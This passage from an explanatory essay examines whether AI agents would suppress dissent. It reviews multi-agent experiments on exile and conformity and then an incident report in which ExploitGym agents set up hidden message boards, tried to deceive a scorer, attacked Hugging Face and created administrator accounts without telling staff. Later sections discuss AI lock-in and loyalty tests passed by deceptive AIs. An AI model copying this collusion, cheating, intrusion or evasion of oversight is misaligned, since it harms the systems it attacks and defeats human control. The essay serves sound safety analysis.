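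In one town, two agents became disillusioned with the local government and set fire to the town hall, a pier and an office tower. According to alphai.cz (2026), the other agents then drafted a proposal for removal, and one of the arsonists, Mira, voted for her own removal. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a government deleting an opponent. But the agents were responding to arson, and one vote in one town isn't enough to tell how they would have treated an agent who only complained.

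Akkil and colleagues also found that agents behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves. A model that tolerates dissent in a test with its own copies might therefore join a purge alongside different models, or the other way round.

How victims respond also matters to a ruler. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put agents from 15 models into teams and asked them to share out points. In one version, two members of an agent's own team targeted it while the rest went along. On 13 of the 15 models, the victims mostly withdrew, keeping 8 or 9 of every 10 points for themselves. When another team did the persecuting, many agents paid to leave, including some whose models had never said they would. Nearly all that left joined a neutral third team. Victims who later had a chance to give points to a persecutor gave almost none.

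Few of the options in these games would exist under a singleton. For example, there would be no neutral team to join. A persecuted AI could still withhold effort, and the ruler would then lose useful work even from AIs it had not removed.

### Charters and mediators

Institutions may affect how willing a government is to suppress its opponents. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a state with 17 agents, including ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister. They gave the agents traumatic memories, hidden agendas and beliefs such as "Power is the only currency that matters". Over ten legislative sessions, the agents faced a budget crisis and a water shortage.

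The Power-Preservation Index measures how much agents talk about keeping power at the public's expense. A program scans speeches, bills and media reports for eight kinds of language and gives severe cases more weight. One kind is opposition suppression, such as a proposal to ban the minority party from a debate.

| Institutions | Power-Preservation Index | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Weak charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 |
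| Charter of principles, free debate | 0.92 | 6 |
| Charter of principles, AI mediator | 0.45 | 9 |

The charter told legislators and the executive to include minorities, be open about trade-offs and put public welfare first. The mediator summarised the arguments and suggested compromises. With both in place, the index fell by about three quarters and the government passed more laws.

The charter added these principles to the agents' prompts, so the lower score partly reflects agents following instructions. A real ruler could ignore a charter or rewrite the prompts. The index also counts words, so a government that quietly excluded its opponents could score better than one that threatened to and never did. Because the index combines eight categories, we can't tell from a lower total how much suppression of the opposition fell. Still, the experiment suggests that the same models can behave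 very differently under different institutions, which is evidence against the idea that AI governments suppress dissent whatever their rules.

### How the majority absorbs dissent

None of the agents so far had to stop disagreeing to stay in the group, but agents often stop disagreeing without any threat. In an early study of this, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025, first appeared in 2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested how large a group could reach agreement. They gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random, then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it what all the others supported, and asked it to choose again.

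In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. With most models, agents were less likely to follow the majority as the group grew. The estimated size limit for a group to reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group tested. Informal human groups usually stay below about 300.

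The researchers split a group of 150 Llama agents every time it failed to agree, which left smaller groups that held together. These models' limits on group size are now mainly of historical interest, but the trend suggests that more capable models could keep much larger groups united.

A meaningless choice gives nobody a reason to dissent. A later study by some of the same researchers used opinions that models care about, or at least consistently prefer. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. They found that two numbers predict an agent's choice quite well:

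P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the chance that an agent supports the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number m runs from −1 if everyone else supports the second opinion to 1 if everyone else supports the first. The majority force β measures how strongly the agent follows the others, and the bias h measures the agent's own preference.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a slight preference for the first opinion. If the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 60 percent of the time, so support for it grows. But if only 10 percent of the group supports it, an agent chooses it 6 percent of the time. Support then shrinks and settles at 3 or 4 percent, even though every agent would lean towards that opinion if the group were evenly split. If h were 0.5, an agent would choose the first opinion 23 percent of the time when 10 percent of the group supported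 it, and support would recover.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split. They use the word more broadly than usual, applying it to tea and coffee as well as human rights. Groups of agents running Gemma 3 27B could stay misaligned on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, and groups running a version of ChatGPT could do so on about 30 percent. On one question about gender, 50 Gemma agents who started evenly split moved to one side, but when 45 of them started on the other side, the group nearly always settled there. The agents always returned to supporting renewable energy.

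The agents in these groups had no memory, even of their own last answer, so a different agent might voice the minority view each time, and no lasting faction held it. A ruler that deleted whichever agent had just dissented would gain nothing, because the remaining agents would be as likely to dissent as before.

### The few who can tip a group

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. In the gender example, 35 stubborn agents moved the 50 ordinary ones to the other side, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. For some other opinions, stubborn agents numbering less than 10 percent of the group were enough.

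Their equations also imply that stubborn agents have more influence when they agree with the group's underlying preference. With β at 2 and h at 0.1, it takes about 28 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones to push a group away from the opinion it prefers, but only about 11 to bring it back. If most AIs privately leaned towards protecting humans but had settled on the opposite, a fairly small number of AIs that refused to conform might switch the group back. A ruler that wanted to prevent this would have to remove them before the group switched, because removing them afterwards wouldn't reverse the change.

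In threshold models of dissent, subjects know what they want but wait for others to act first. In this model, by contrast, seeing a majority changes what each agent supports. The difference matters to a ruler because subjects that are only waiting could suddenly turn on it, unlike subjects that have changed their minds.

### Agreement in words only

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside models to find out which of these happens. They asked questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia?" A model has to work out that the country is Spain before it can answer Madrid. Scripted agents then all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, without mentioning either country.

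With three of these agents against it, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 90 percent of the time, while three other models gave in between 8 and 39 percent of the time. Ni and Zou then used a tool that estimates which words a model is inclined to produce. When those three models gave the majority's answer, the original step (Spain in this example) was still among the top 100 candidates much more often than an unrelated step was. The gap was 85 percentage points in one model and 22 and 24 in the other two. In Llama it was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the model couldn't see its earlier answer.

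The agents had therefore adopted the majority's answer but kept the premise behind their own. Ni and Zou call them silent dissenters, but stress that representing a premise isn't the same as believing it. And a model that can still work out where a church stands doesn't necessarily have a suppressed goal. If the result did extend to goals, absorption would be less final than it looks, and a ruler would have reason to inspect, and perhaps retrain, AIs that had already agreed with it.

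Memory also seemed to protect dissent. One small Qwen model gave in on 8 percent of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89 percent when Ni and Zou hid it. A ruler that controlled its subjects' memories might be able to produce agreement without threats.

This agreement would lead to worse advice. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), debate among agents can expose errors but can also suppress correct minority opinions. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) states a related drawback in its title.

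### A dissenter that never gives in

Pressure to conform doesn't work on an agent that never changes its position. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put such agents into a population of 104 and instructed them to hold and argue for the most extreme position on every question, whatever the others said.

In a simulated election, five extremists moved the average answer about 2.8 or 2.9 points towards their position on a seven-point scale when the agents ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it moved only 0.9 points. In a simulated financial crisis, the average moved 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with ten.

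This looks like a much stronger effect than in the study of conformity, where tipping a group often took many stubborn agents. One likely reason is that these extremists could make arguments, while the stubborn agents appeared only as names on a list. But Chen and colleagues measured the shift from a survey taken before any discussion. They didn't run the same discussions without an extremist, so some of the shift may have come from the agents alarming each other. The tiny difference between the results with one extremist and with ten makes this more plausible.

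An experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma allowed a better comparison, because the same population also played without extremists, who always defected. Agents running on GPT-5.5 cooperated 95 percent of the time without extremists and 83 percent of the time with them. Part of that drop was the extremists' own defections.

If one determined dissenter can sway a large population, a ruler has a strong reason to remove it early. But the ruler could also use the same method by placing a few loyalists whose views never change among its subjects. No agent in this experiment could exile another, so the experiment didn't test whether a group would remove such a dissenter before it persuaded them.

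### What small groups of prompted agents can't show

The argument about AI rulers concerns systems with lasting goals, but these agents got most of their goals from a prompt. In the fishing game, changing one note raised the share of agents that accepted their own exile from 2.5 percent to 91 percent. An AI with a long-held aim would presumably not abandon it because of a sentence on a ballot. The results are therefore better evidence about obedient subjects than about rulers, and they suggest that whoever writes the agents' instructions has a great deal of power.

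The stakes were also artificial. Exile from a 12-round game barely affects what an agent could achieve outside it, so an agent's willingness to vote for its own removal is weak evidence of how an AI with plans of its own would behave. Its willingness to remove others is weak evidence too, because an agent that expects no future has no reason to worry that it will be removed next.

Another weakness is that the agents in the conformity study had no memory, so they couldn't form a faction, bear a grudge or notice that dissenters kept disappearing. Agents in longer experiments have notes to read, but Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes memory as a structural problem for groups of agents, because they have to trust compressed records of what they did before.

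In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody has yet created a true society of AI agents. They think one would need shared rules, real autonomy, members with their own objectives, and enough members interacting for long enough to produce patterns that no member produces alone. By this standard, five agents in a fishing game are too few, and a thousand agents choosing between two labels have no objectives. The agents that organised themselves at OpenAI are a rare case from outside such games.

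Many of the experiments also used small or older models, and more capable ones may behave differently. The evidence so far is worrying, because more capable models tend to follow majorities more closely, and extended reasoning made them more willing to exile a member when fish were scarce.

These experiments show that current agents can write a law that removes one of their own, vote for it and let it take effect. But none of them gave the agents the central choice in the six steps. A closer test would give one group lasting power and goals that harm people, let an agent object on the people's behalf, and allow the others to protect it, ignore it or cut it off. The test would also need to run long enough for the agents that helped remove the first objector to have reason to worry about themselves.

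## What happened when 1,200 AI agents organised themselves?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI formed a more elaborate society than any of these experiments produced. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

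*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how these agents treated each other. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, without payment from the company, and analysed the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts.

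### A request for help

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them noticed that other agents were using the same internal service to install software. It used the service to post a request for help, and this became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

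Agents had been leaving each other notes this way since May. In early July they overloaded the service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, accidentally erasing an earlier board. The staff leading the response didn't yet understand what the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had started at least two new boards. The founder of the main one didn't know about the other, so this kind of organisation didn't depend on one unusually inventive agent.

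Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting these flags, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how they got them. But the agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym and thought the scorer would check, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find out how the scorer worked. Their mistake about the scorer was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others that cheating had worked.

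### Who was in charge?

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes and unfinished projects, reasoning that the new agent could take over the research. The new agent divided the work among hundreds of others, many of which passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments during its active periods, starting nearer 20 percent and falling to about 5 percent by 11 July. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to it.

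Nobody had elected the successor, and it had no obvious way to make other agents obey. It had time, good notes and a plan, which seems to have been enough to lead agents that wanted the same thing. When the attack on Hugging Face gathered pace, other agents became the main organisers of the attack, and the investigators describe no struggle over the change. In the coalition model, members have to fear a colleague that becomes too strong, but these agents had little reason to, because a leader couldn't use its influence to remove them or take their computing budgets.

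They also developed rules. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, or STOP to halt an activity. Shared files and projects had owners. One team had agreed that only the owner could change a certain file, but the file disappeared and the owner stopped answering. Another agent had a backup but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what a teammate had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when the countdown ended without a veto. The owner later returned and thanked it.

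This resembles the law without a government that Hadfield and Weingast describe, except that hardly any agents seem to have enforced it. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and wondered whether the culprit was reckless or malicious. A third complained on the board that a group blocking its work had ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents started signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

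All these quarrels were about agents getting in each other's way. None of them was about whether the group should be attacking another company.

### Volunteers

Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mostly agents with little budget left. Many volunteers had also already seen the flag for their task and believed this disqualified them.

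One recruit promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose, that the results would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. In its private reasoning, the recruit noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness and the benefit to others mattered more. It appears to have taken part in the experiment, though the investigators couldn't confirm this.

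Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* lists these sacrifices among the strangest findings. They were often smaller than they sound, because an agent that thinks it has already failed gives up very little. One agent with more to lose had invented one of the risky experiments but pulled out minutes before its turn to try it, because it thought the danger to its own task outweighed what the others would learn. The investigators mention no reprisal, although the agent's run was about to end anyway.

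### Who objected?

Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. At most about 50 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy. But an agent that read the board once, disapproved and left probably isn't among the 533, so the true share that refused may be somewhat higher.

Agents often knew that they were doing something OpenAI hadn't intended. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts only rarely changed what agents did. They and OpenAI do describe some exceptions:

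| What the agent objected to | What it did | How others reacted |
|---|---|---|
| The attack (a few agents) | Decided in private to stay out | They probably never knew |
| The attack | Posted a message declining to take part | Not reported |
| Copying private data | Took destructive action to stop it | Not reported |
| Deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines | Held back, but kept using stolen access | Not reported |
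| Emailing the owner of a dataset | Vetoed the plan | The agent that proposed it obeyed |
| Running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system | Paused, then went ahead | One told it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline |

The third row comes closest to open resistance, but OpenAI gives no details of what happened. The only message it quotes at that point is the refusal in the second row.

The veto is the clearest case of an objection that worked. An agent had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the others to consent or veto. One vetoed it, and the first agent dropped the idea immediately. The veto limited only the group's tactics, and the attack continued. Judging by its handle, the agent that cast the veto had also found the login details used in the attack, so the objection came from a useful member of the group.

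The last row shows how little it could take to overcome an agent's doubt. The agent had written that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, but it treated a message from another agent as permission, even though the message had no more authority than the first agent's own judgment.

Most of the agents that refused in private just left without objecting publicly. If some agents joined because their peers had, a visible refusal could have given them a reason to hesitate. Nothing in the reasoning the investigators quote suggests that the ones that refused kept quiet out of fear, as Kuran's citizens do, but their silence would have had much the same effect on the other agents.

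None of the agents told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. One decided it wasn't its task to report exposed login details. Others saw no obvious way to report and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were a reasonable authority. A clearly marked way to contact staff might have led a few agents to report, but it wouldn't have affected the many that never thought of informing anyone.

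### Did anyone punish the objectors?

Neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI describes any agent punishing, threatening or excluding another for objecting, whereas Titotal's AI mafia would kill any AI that refused to join. The incident therefore supports only part of step 5, in which other AIs comply with an elimination or help. Hundreds of agents helped with something that many of them recognised as wrong, but there are no reports that they eliminated those who refused.

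The absence of reported punishment is weak evidence that none happened, because nobody seems to have looked for it. Wijk and colleagues had every transcript searched for twelve kinds of behaviour, which didn't include punishing objectors. A search for team structures might have picked up punishment, but they didn't have time to read much of the output. Another search found what they call interesting examples of conflict between agents, but they don't describe most of them.

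The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). These AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

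The record has gaps. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain entries that agents falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and could remove any information that wasn't public, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They didn't examine what agents did after 13 July.

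Even a determined group would have had few ways to punish anyone. Agents could ignore an objector, refuse to help it or overwrite its files, but there is no sign that they could cut off its computing power. They also had little reason to punish an agent that left quietly, since it did them no harm. An agent that reported them to OpenAI could have ended the project. No agent did, so the group never faced the kind of dissenter that a ruling AI would have most reason to eliminate.

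### Why did they stick together?

Wijk and colleagues had an AI list the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Each agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't check the results in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
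| To gain shared tools or login details | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or they were dividing it up | 25 |
| To reset the software in their own task | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

Shared goals best explain why so many joined. Nearly all these agents wanted to get past the same scorer, and a trick that worked for one would probably work for the rest. One agent's success also took nothing away from another's, whereas two AIs that each want to rule the world can't both succeed. These agents were therefore unusually easy to unite.

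Shared goals don't explain why agents worked so hard for each other, because each could have waited for another to find the trick. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents waiting like this, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly. Some wrote that they were helping even though their own task wouldn't benefit. A wish to help peers explains the free sharing and the risky experiments better than it explains the decision to attack, since only 21 of the 100 agents gave it as a reason for attacking.

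Imitation is harder to measure. About 20 percent of agents on the board were taking part when one of them found a method that worked, and the share then rose quickly to over 90 percent. This could have been a cascade, in which each agent joined because others had, or hundreds of agents could have separately decided that the attack was now worth trying. The agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason was clearly influenced by the others, but only controlled studies of conformity can show how common such influence is.

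Pressure seems to have mattered most when agents had something to lose. It consisted of arguments, deadlines and reminders of promises, and the investigators quote no threats. A ruler could apply more pressure, but it took surprisingly little to make these agents give way.

OpenAI's training may underlie all these explanations. The model that drove the incident was unreleased, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During training, some agents had found ways to communicate without permission, and the training had reinforced this behaviour. Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have treated requests from their peers as instructions, and one researcher told the team that the training in collaboration could explain this. If so, the agents were united partly because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate, and we can learn less from the incident about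 how AIs in general would behave.

The setting also mattered. OpenAI tested models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. It is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. This should make them harder to recruit for an attack. It might also make them harder for a dissenting AI to recruit against a ruler, if the training teaches them to distrust anyone without official authority.

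### Similar agents with short lives

About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company. This fits the argument that similar training produces allies, but it can't show how agents from rival companies would have treated each other. The agents also had nearly the same task and the same reason to cheat, so they had less to disagree about than a group with different goals would have had.

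The agents also had little time to turn on each other. At about 01:30 on 12 July, less than a day after the attack took off, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended them, but don't know which. All eleven agents that an AI reader had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. An agent that runs for only a few days has little reason to worry that another will turn on it next month, or to remove a rival before it grows stronger.

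Parts of the organisation outlasted its members. On 13 July the remaining agents had a new coordinator, which helped introduce the signed messages. Agents that found the board after that date also signed their messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services.

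The agents broke into other people's computers, but they never governed anyone, and OpenAI could still switch them off. After a security alert that same day, OpenAI's staff stopped the active ExploitGym runs. Over the following hours, they shut down the message boards and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

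## Once established, would an AI government last?

OpenAI's staff ended the agents' organisation within hours because they controlled the computers it ran on. Nobody would have that control over a singleton, and according to the last of the six steps, its rule would last indefinitely.

A few years ago, this prediction had little detailed argument behind it. Holden Karnofsky had written a series of blog posts on why this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he acknowledged that lock-in was one of the weakest parts of the series. Lock-in is a state in which a society's institutions or values become very unlikely to change for a very long time. Karnofsky called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman developed the argument at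 length in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). *AGI and Lock-in* defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

### How a government could stop changing

Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. They argue that it could then pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that anyone is likely to do this.

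The institution has to preserve a precise understanding of its purpose. Written rules do this badly because the people who write them can't foresee every case. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers, for example, what they think of genetic engineering. But an AI could spend years discussing hypothetical cases with the institution's founders, and the institution could store that AI and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case came up. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

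It also needs loyal staff. AIs would do all the work its survival depended on, so it wouldn't have to rely on people who might refuse orders. Developers haven't solved the problem of making AIs loyal, but Finnveden and colleagues think an institution without rivals would face an easier version of it. Its AIs would only need to be about as capable as humans. The institution could spend years examining each design, since no competitor would overtake it, and then make as many copies as it liked.

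The institution would then have to watch everyone else. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. An AI using that much would cost about $88,000 a year to watch one person around the clock, or $880 if computing became a hundred times cheaper. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch people so closely. It might only have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. Other AIs would be harder to watch, because a watcher may not understand what a more capable AI is doing. The institution might therefore have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

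Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that an institution could store its values and defend itself than that it could keep its AIs loyal. They know of no convincing reason why total stability would be impossible, but they can't rule out every way an AI's goals might change. They also assume that somebody has learned to align AI. If nobody does, they expect misaligned AIs to end up ruling, and they don't discuss whether such a government would be stable. A misaligned ruler could use the same methods, but only if it could give its subordinates the goals it intended, which its own makers failed to do.

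### How human autocracies lost their grip

Human dictators have wanted to rule forever too. *The totalitarian threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, though Hitler had faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes softened only under later leaders.

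Caplan thinks communism changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. They had also seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He rejects the popular explanation that communism changed because it didn't work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

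This put such regimes in a dilemma. If they let officials learn about the outside world, some future leaders would lose faith in the system. If they cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, they would stop learning from other countries and eventually fall so far behind that a rival could conquer them. A world government would face neither danger, because there would be no outside world.

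Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would have made regimes like the Soviet Union last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat came from doubters inside the party who kept quiet and were promoted. A government would need something like mind-reading to find them, and Caplan suggests that brain scans might one day make this possible.

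| What a lasting regime needs | How human autocracies lost it | What an AI government could try |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed aims | New leaders wanted something else | Store the original ruler and consult it |
| Loyal enforcers | Officials quietly lost faith | Test a design thoroughly, then copy it |
| A ruler who doesn't die | Stalin and Mao died in office | Keep copies in many places |
| Warning of danger | Subordinates were afraid to report bad news | Watch constantly and inspect subordinates' thoughts |
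| No outside rival | Germany lost a war, and Soviet officials could see a richer West | Rule the whole world |

The table may make death look more important than it is. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without aging the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer. Most dictators lose power some other way before they die, often to their own colleagues. Caplan also had few cases, and he admits that the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so interconnected that they basically count as one.

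### How small the yearly risk has to be

Even a very stable government will eventually fall if its risk of failure never drops. If it has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, its chance of surviving a century is about 37 percent (0.99^100).

| Chance of failure each year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
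| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 0.00007% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

A 0.1 percent risk of falling each year would be excellent by human standards, but a government would need a risk more than a thousand times lower to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

An AI government would probably withstand natural disasters better than humans would. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. An equally fragile AI government would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving them for a million years. But AIs don't catch diseases, and the main worldwide danger from asteroids and giant volcanoes is dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops. AIs with nuclear power could keep running until the dust settled.

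The risk of collapse can also fall over time. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a government stable enough to last a few decades could use those decades to make itself more secure. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of collapsing in its first century and halves the risk in each century after that. Its chance of lasting forever is about 81 percent. But if the risk stops falling after the fifth century, when it is 0.6 percent a century, the government has only an even chance of lasting another 11,000 years or so. To last much longer, it would have to keep reducing the risk long after the fifth century.

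### Copies that vote

An AI government could reduce some risks by having several copies of an AI vote on each important decision. Suppose three copies each make the wrong choice 1 percent of the time, independently of each other. The majority is then wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, because exactly two copies are wrong in 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 of cases and all three are wrong in one case in a million. With five copies, the majority is wrong about 0.001 percent of the time.

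Majority voting among copies works well against random damage, such as a faulty chip, because chips in different buildings seldom fail together. But identical copies share every flaw in the original. If each copy errs in 1 percent of cases and half of those errors come from a shared flaw, the majority will be wrong in at least 0.5 percent of cases, however many copies vote.

Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only as a defence against changes that are effectively random. To find other problems, they would give copies of the original AI different summaries of a case, or present the arguments in a different order. If the copies kept disagreeing, a cautious institution could choose an option that was safe but not ideal, and keep its AIs away from similar questions. These tests would expose a flaw that affected some copies more than others, but not one that made them all agree on the wrong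 answer.

The ruler could instead use AIs with different designs, which would be less likely to share a flaw. But they would also be more likely to have different goals, so the ruler might create some of the dissenting AIs it was trying to avoid.

### Do old governments rot?

Robin Hanson, who hoped that law among AIs would protect humans, is also one of the main sceptics about lock-in. In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Will World Government Rot?*, he notes that many large systems decay with age. As programmers add features to software, once-separate parts start to depend on each other, and every change becomes harder until somebody replaces the program with a new one. Laws become tangled in a similar way, although a ruler can sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall.

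There is some evidence that states age too. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, so some states lasted for millennia. The study covered 324 states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. These results suggest that a government that looks secure after fifty years may be getting weaker, but that the weakening can stop.

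The main reply to Hanson is that a decaying government may still stay in power. Customers can leave an old firm for a better one, and stronger states can conquer an old empire, but nobody would be able to replace a singleton. Hanson himself writes in another Overcoming Bias post that a world government could more easily preserve itself, even if it was harmful, because it would have no outside threats. But he also expects such a government to promise more than it can deliver, which might bring it down.

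Software degrades largely because people keep changing it to suit new needs. A government could avoid much of this by changing very little, or by regularly resetting its AIs to an earlier, well-tested state. But AIs that forgot everything at each reset couldn't run a country, so they would need notes. Those notes could carry a bad idea from one copy to the next, just as later agents at OpenAI used material that earlier ones had left behind.

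Hanson also doubts that living forever would keep an AI's values the same. He points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that cities, nations and firms can last almost indefinitely, and their values often change greatly. He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind, where learning new facts couldn't affect them, as some people expect. Finnveden and colleagues agree that an AI's values may not be separate, since human values seem to be mixed up with our habits and intuitions, and an AI's might be too. They therefore suggest having AIs that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot. The supervisors wouldn't need to understand every decision, as long as they could stop the catastrophic ones.

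In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about nearly the opposite problem. He thinks existing forms of government are too incompetent to manage the whole world for long, but a better form might be able to. If such a government aimed to survive as long as possible and keep its residents happy, it might prevent any rival from arising while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. Hanson has in mind futarchy, in which voters choose goals and betting markets choose policies, but a competent AI government would raise the same worry.

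### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who expects competition to favour AIs that break the law when they can get away with it, thinks natural selection is another reason to expect change. It affects any population whose members vary, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of copies. Hendrycks thinks AIs will meet all three conditions and evolve much faster than living things, since a human lifetime could contain millions of AI generations. He expects the AIs least constrained by their original programming to improve the fastest and drift the furthest from it.

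Small advantages add up quickly at that speed. Suppose one AI in a million has a quirk that lets it leave 1 percent more copies than the others in each generation. AIs with the quirk will be in the majority after about 1,400 generations. That would take around 35,000 years for humans, but less than four years for AIs that produced a new generation every day.

A singleton could prevent most of this. Error-correcting codes, which store extra data to detect and repair damage, would keep its copies almost exact. The singleton would also decide how many copies of each AI to run, so a quirk would spread only if the ruler's procedures favoured it. Finnveden and colleagues accept that AIs with different jobs would still learn different things, but they think testing and frequent resets would keep the differences small.

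However, if the ruler copies the AIs that pass its loyalty tests, it will copy both loyal AIs and AIs that are merely good at passing. The second kind might be very rare at first, but many rounds of small adjustments and new tests could make them common, especially if loyal AIs did slightly worse on the tests, perhaps because they were honest about their doubts.

Selection would be much harder to stop if several AIs ruled different parts of the world. A ruler that tested every copy and reset its AIs each night might fall behind a rival that didn't, and it would then have to either let itself change or lose power.

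### Building something smarter

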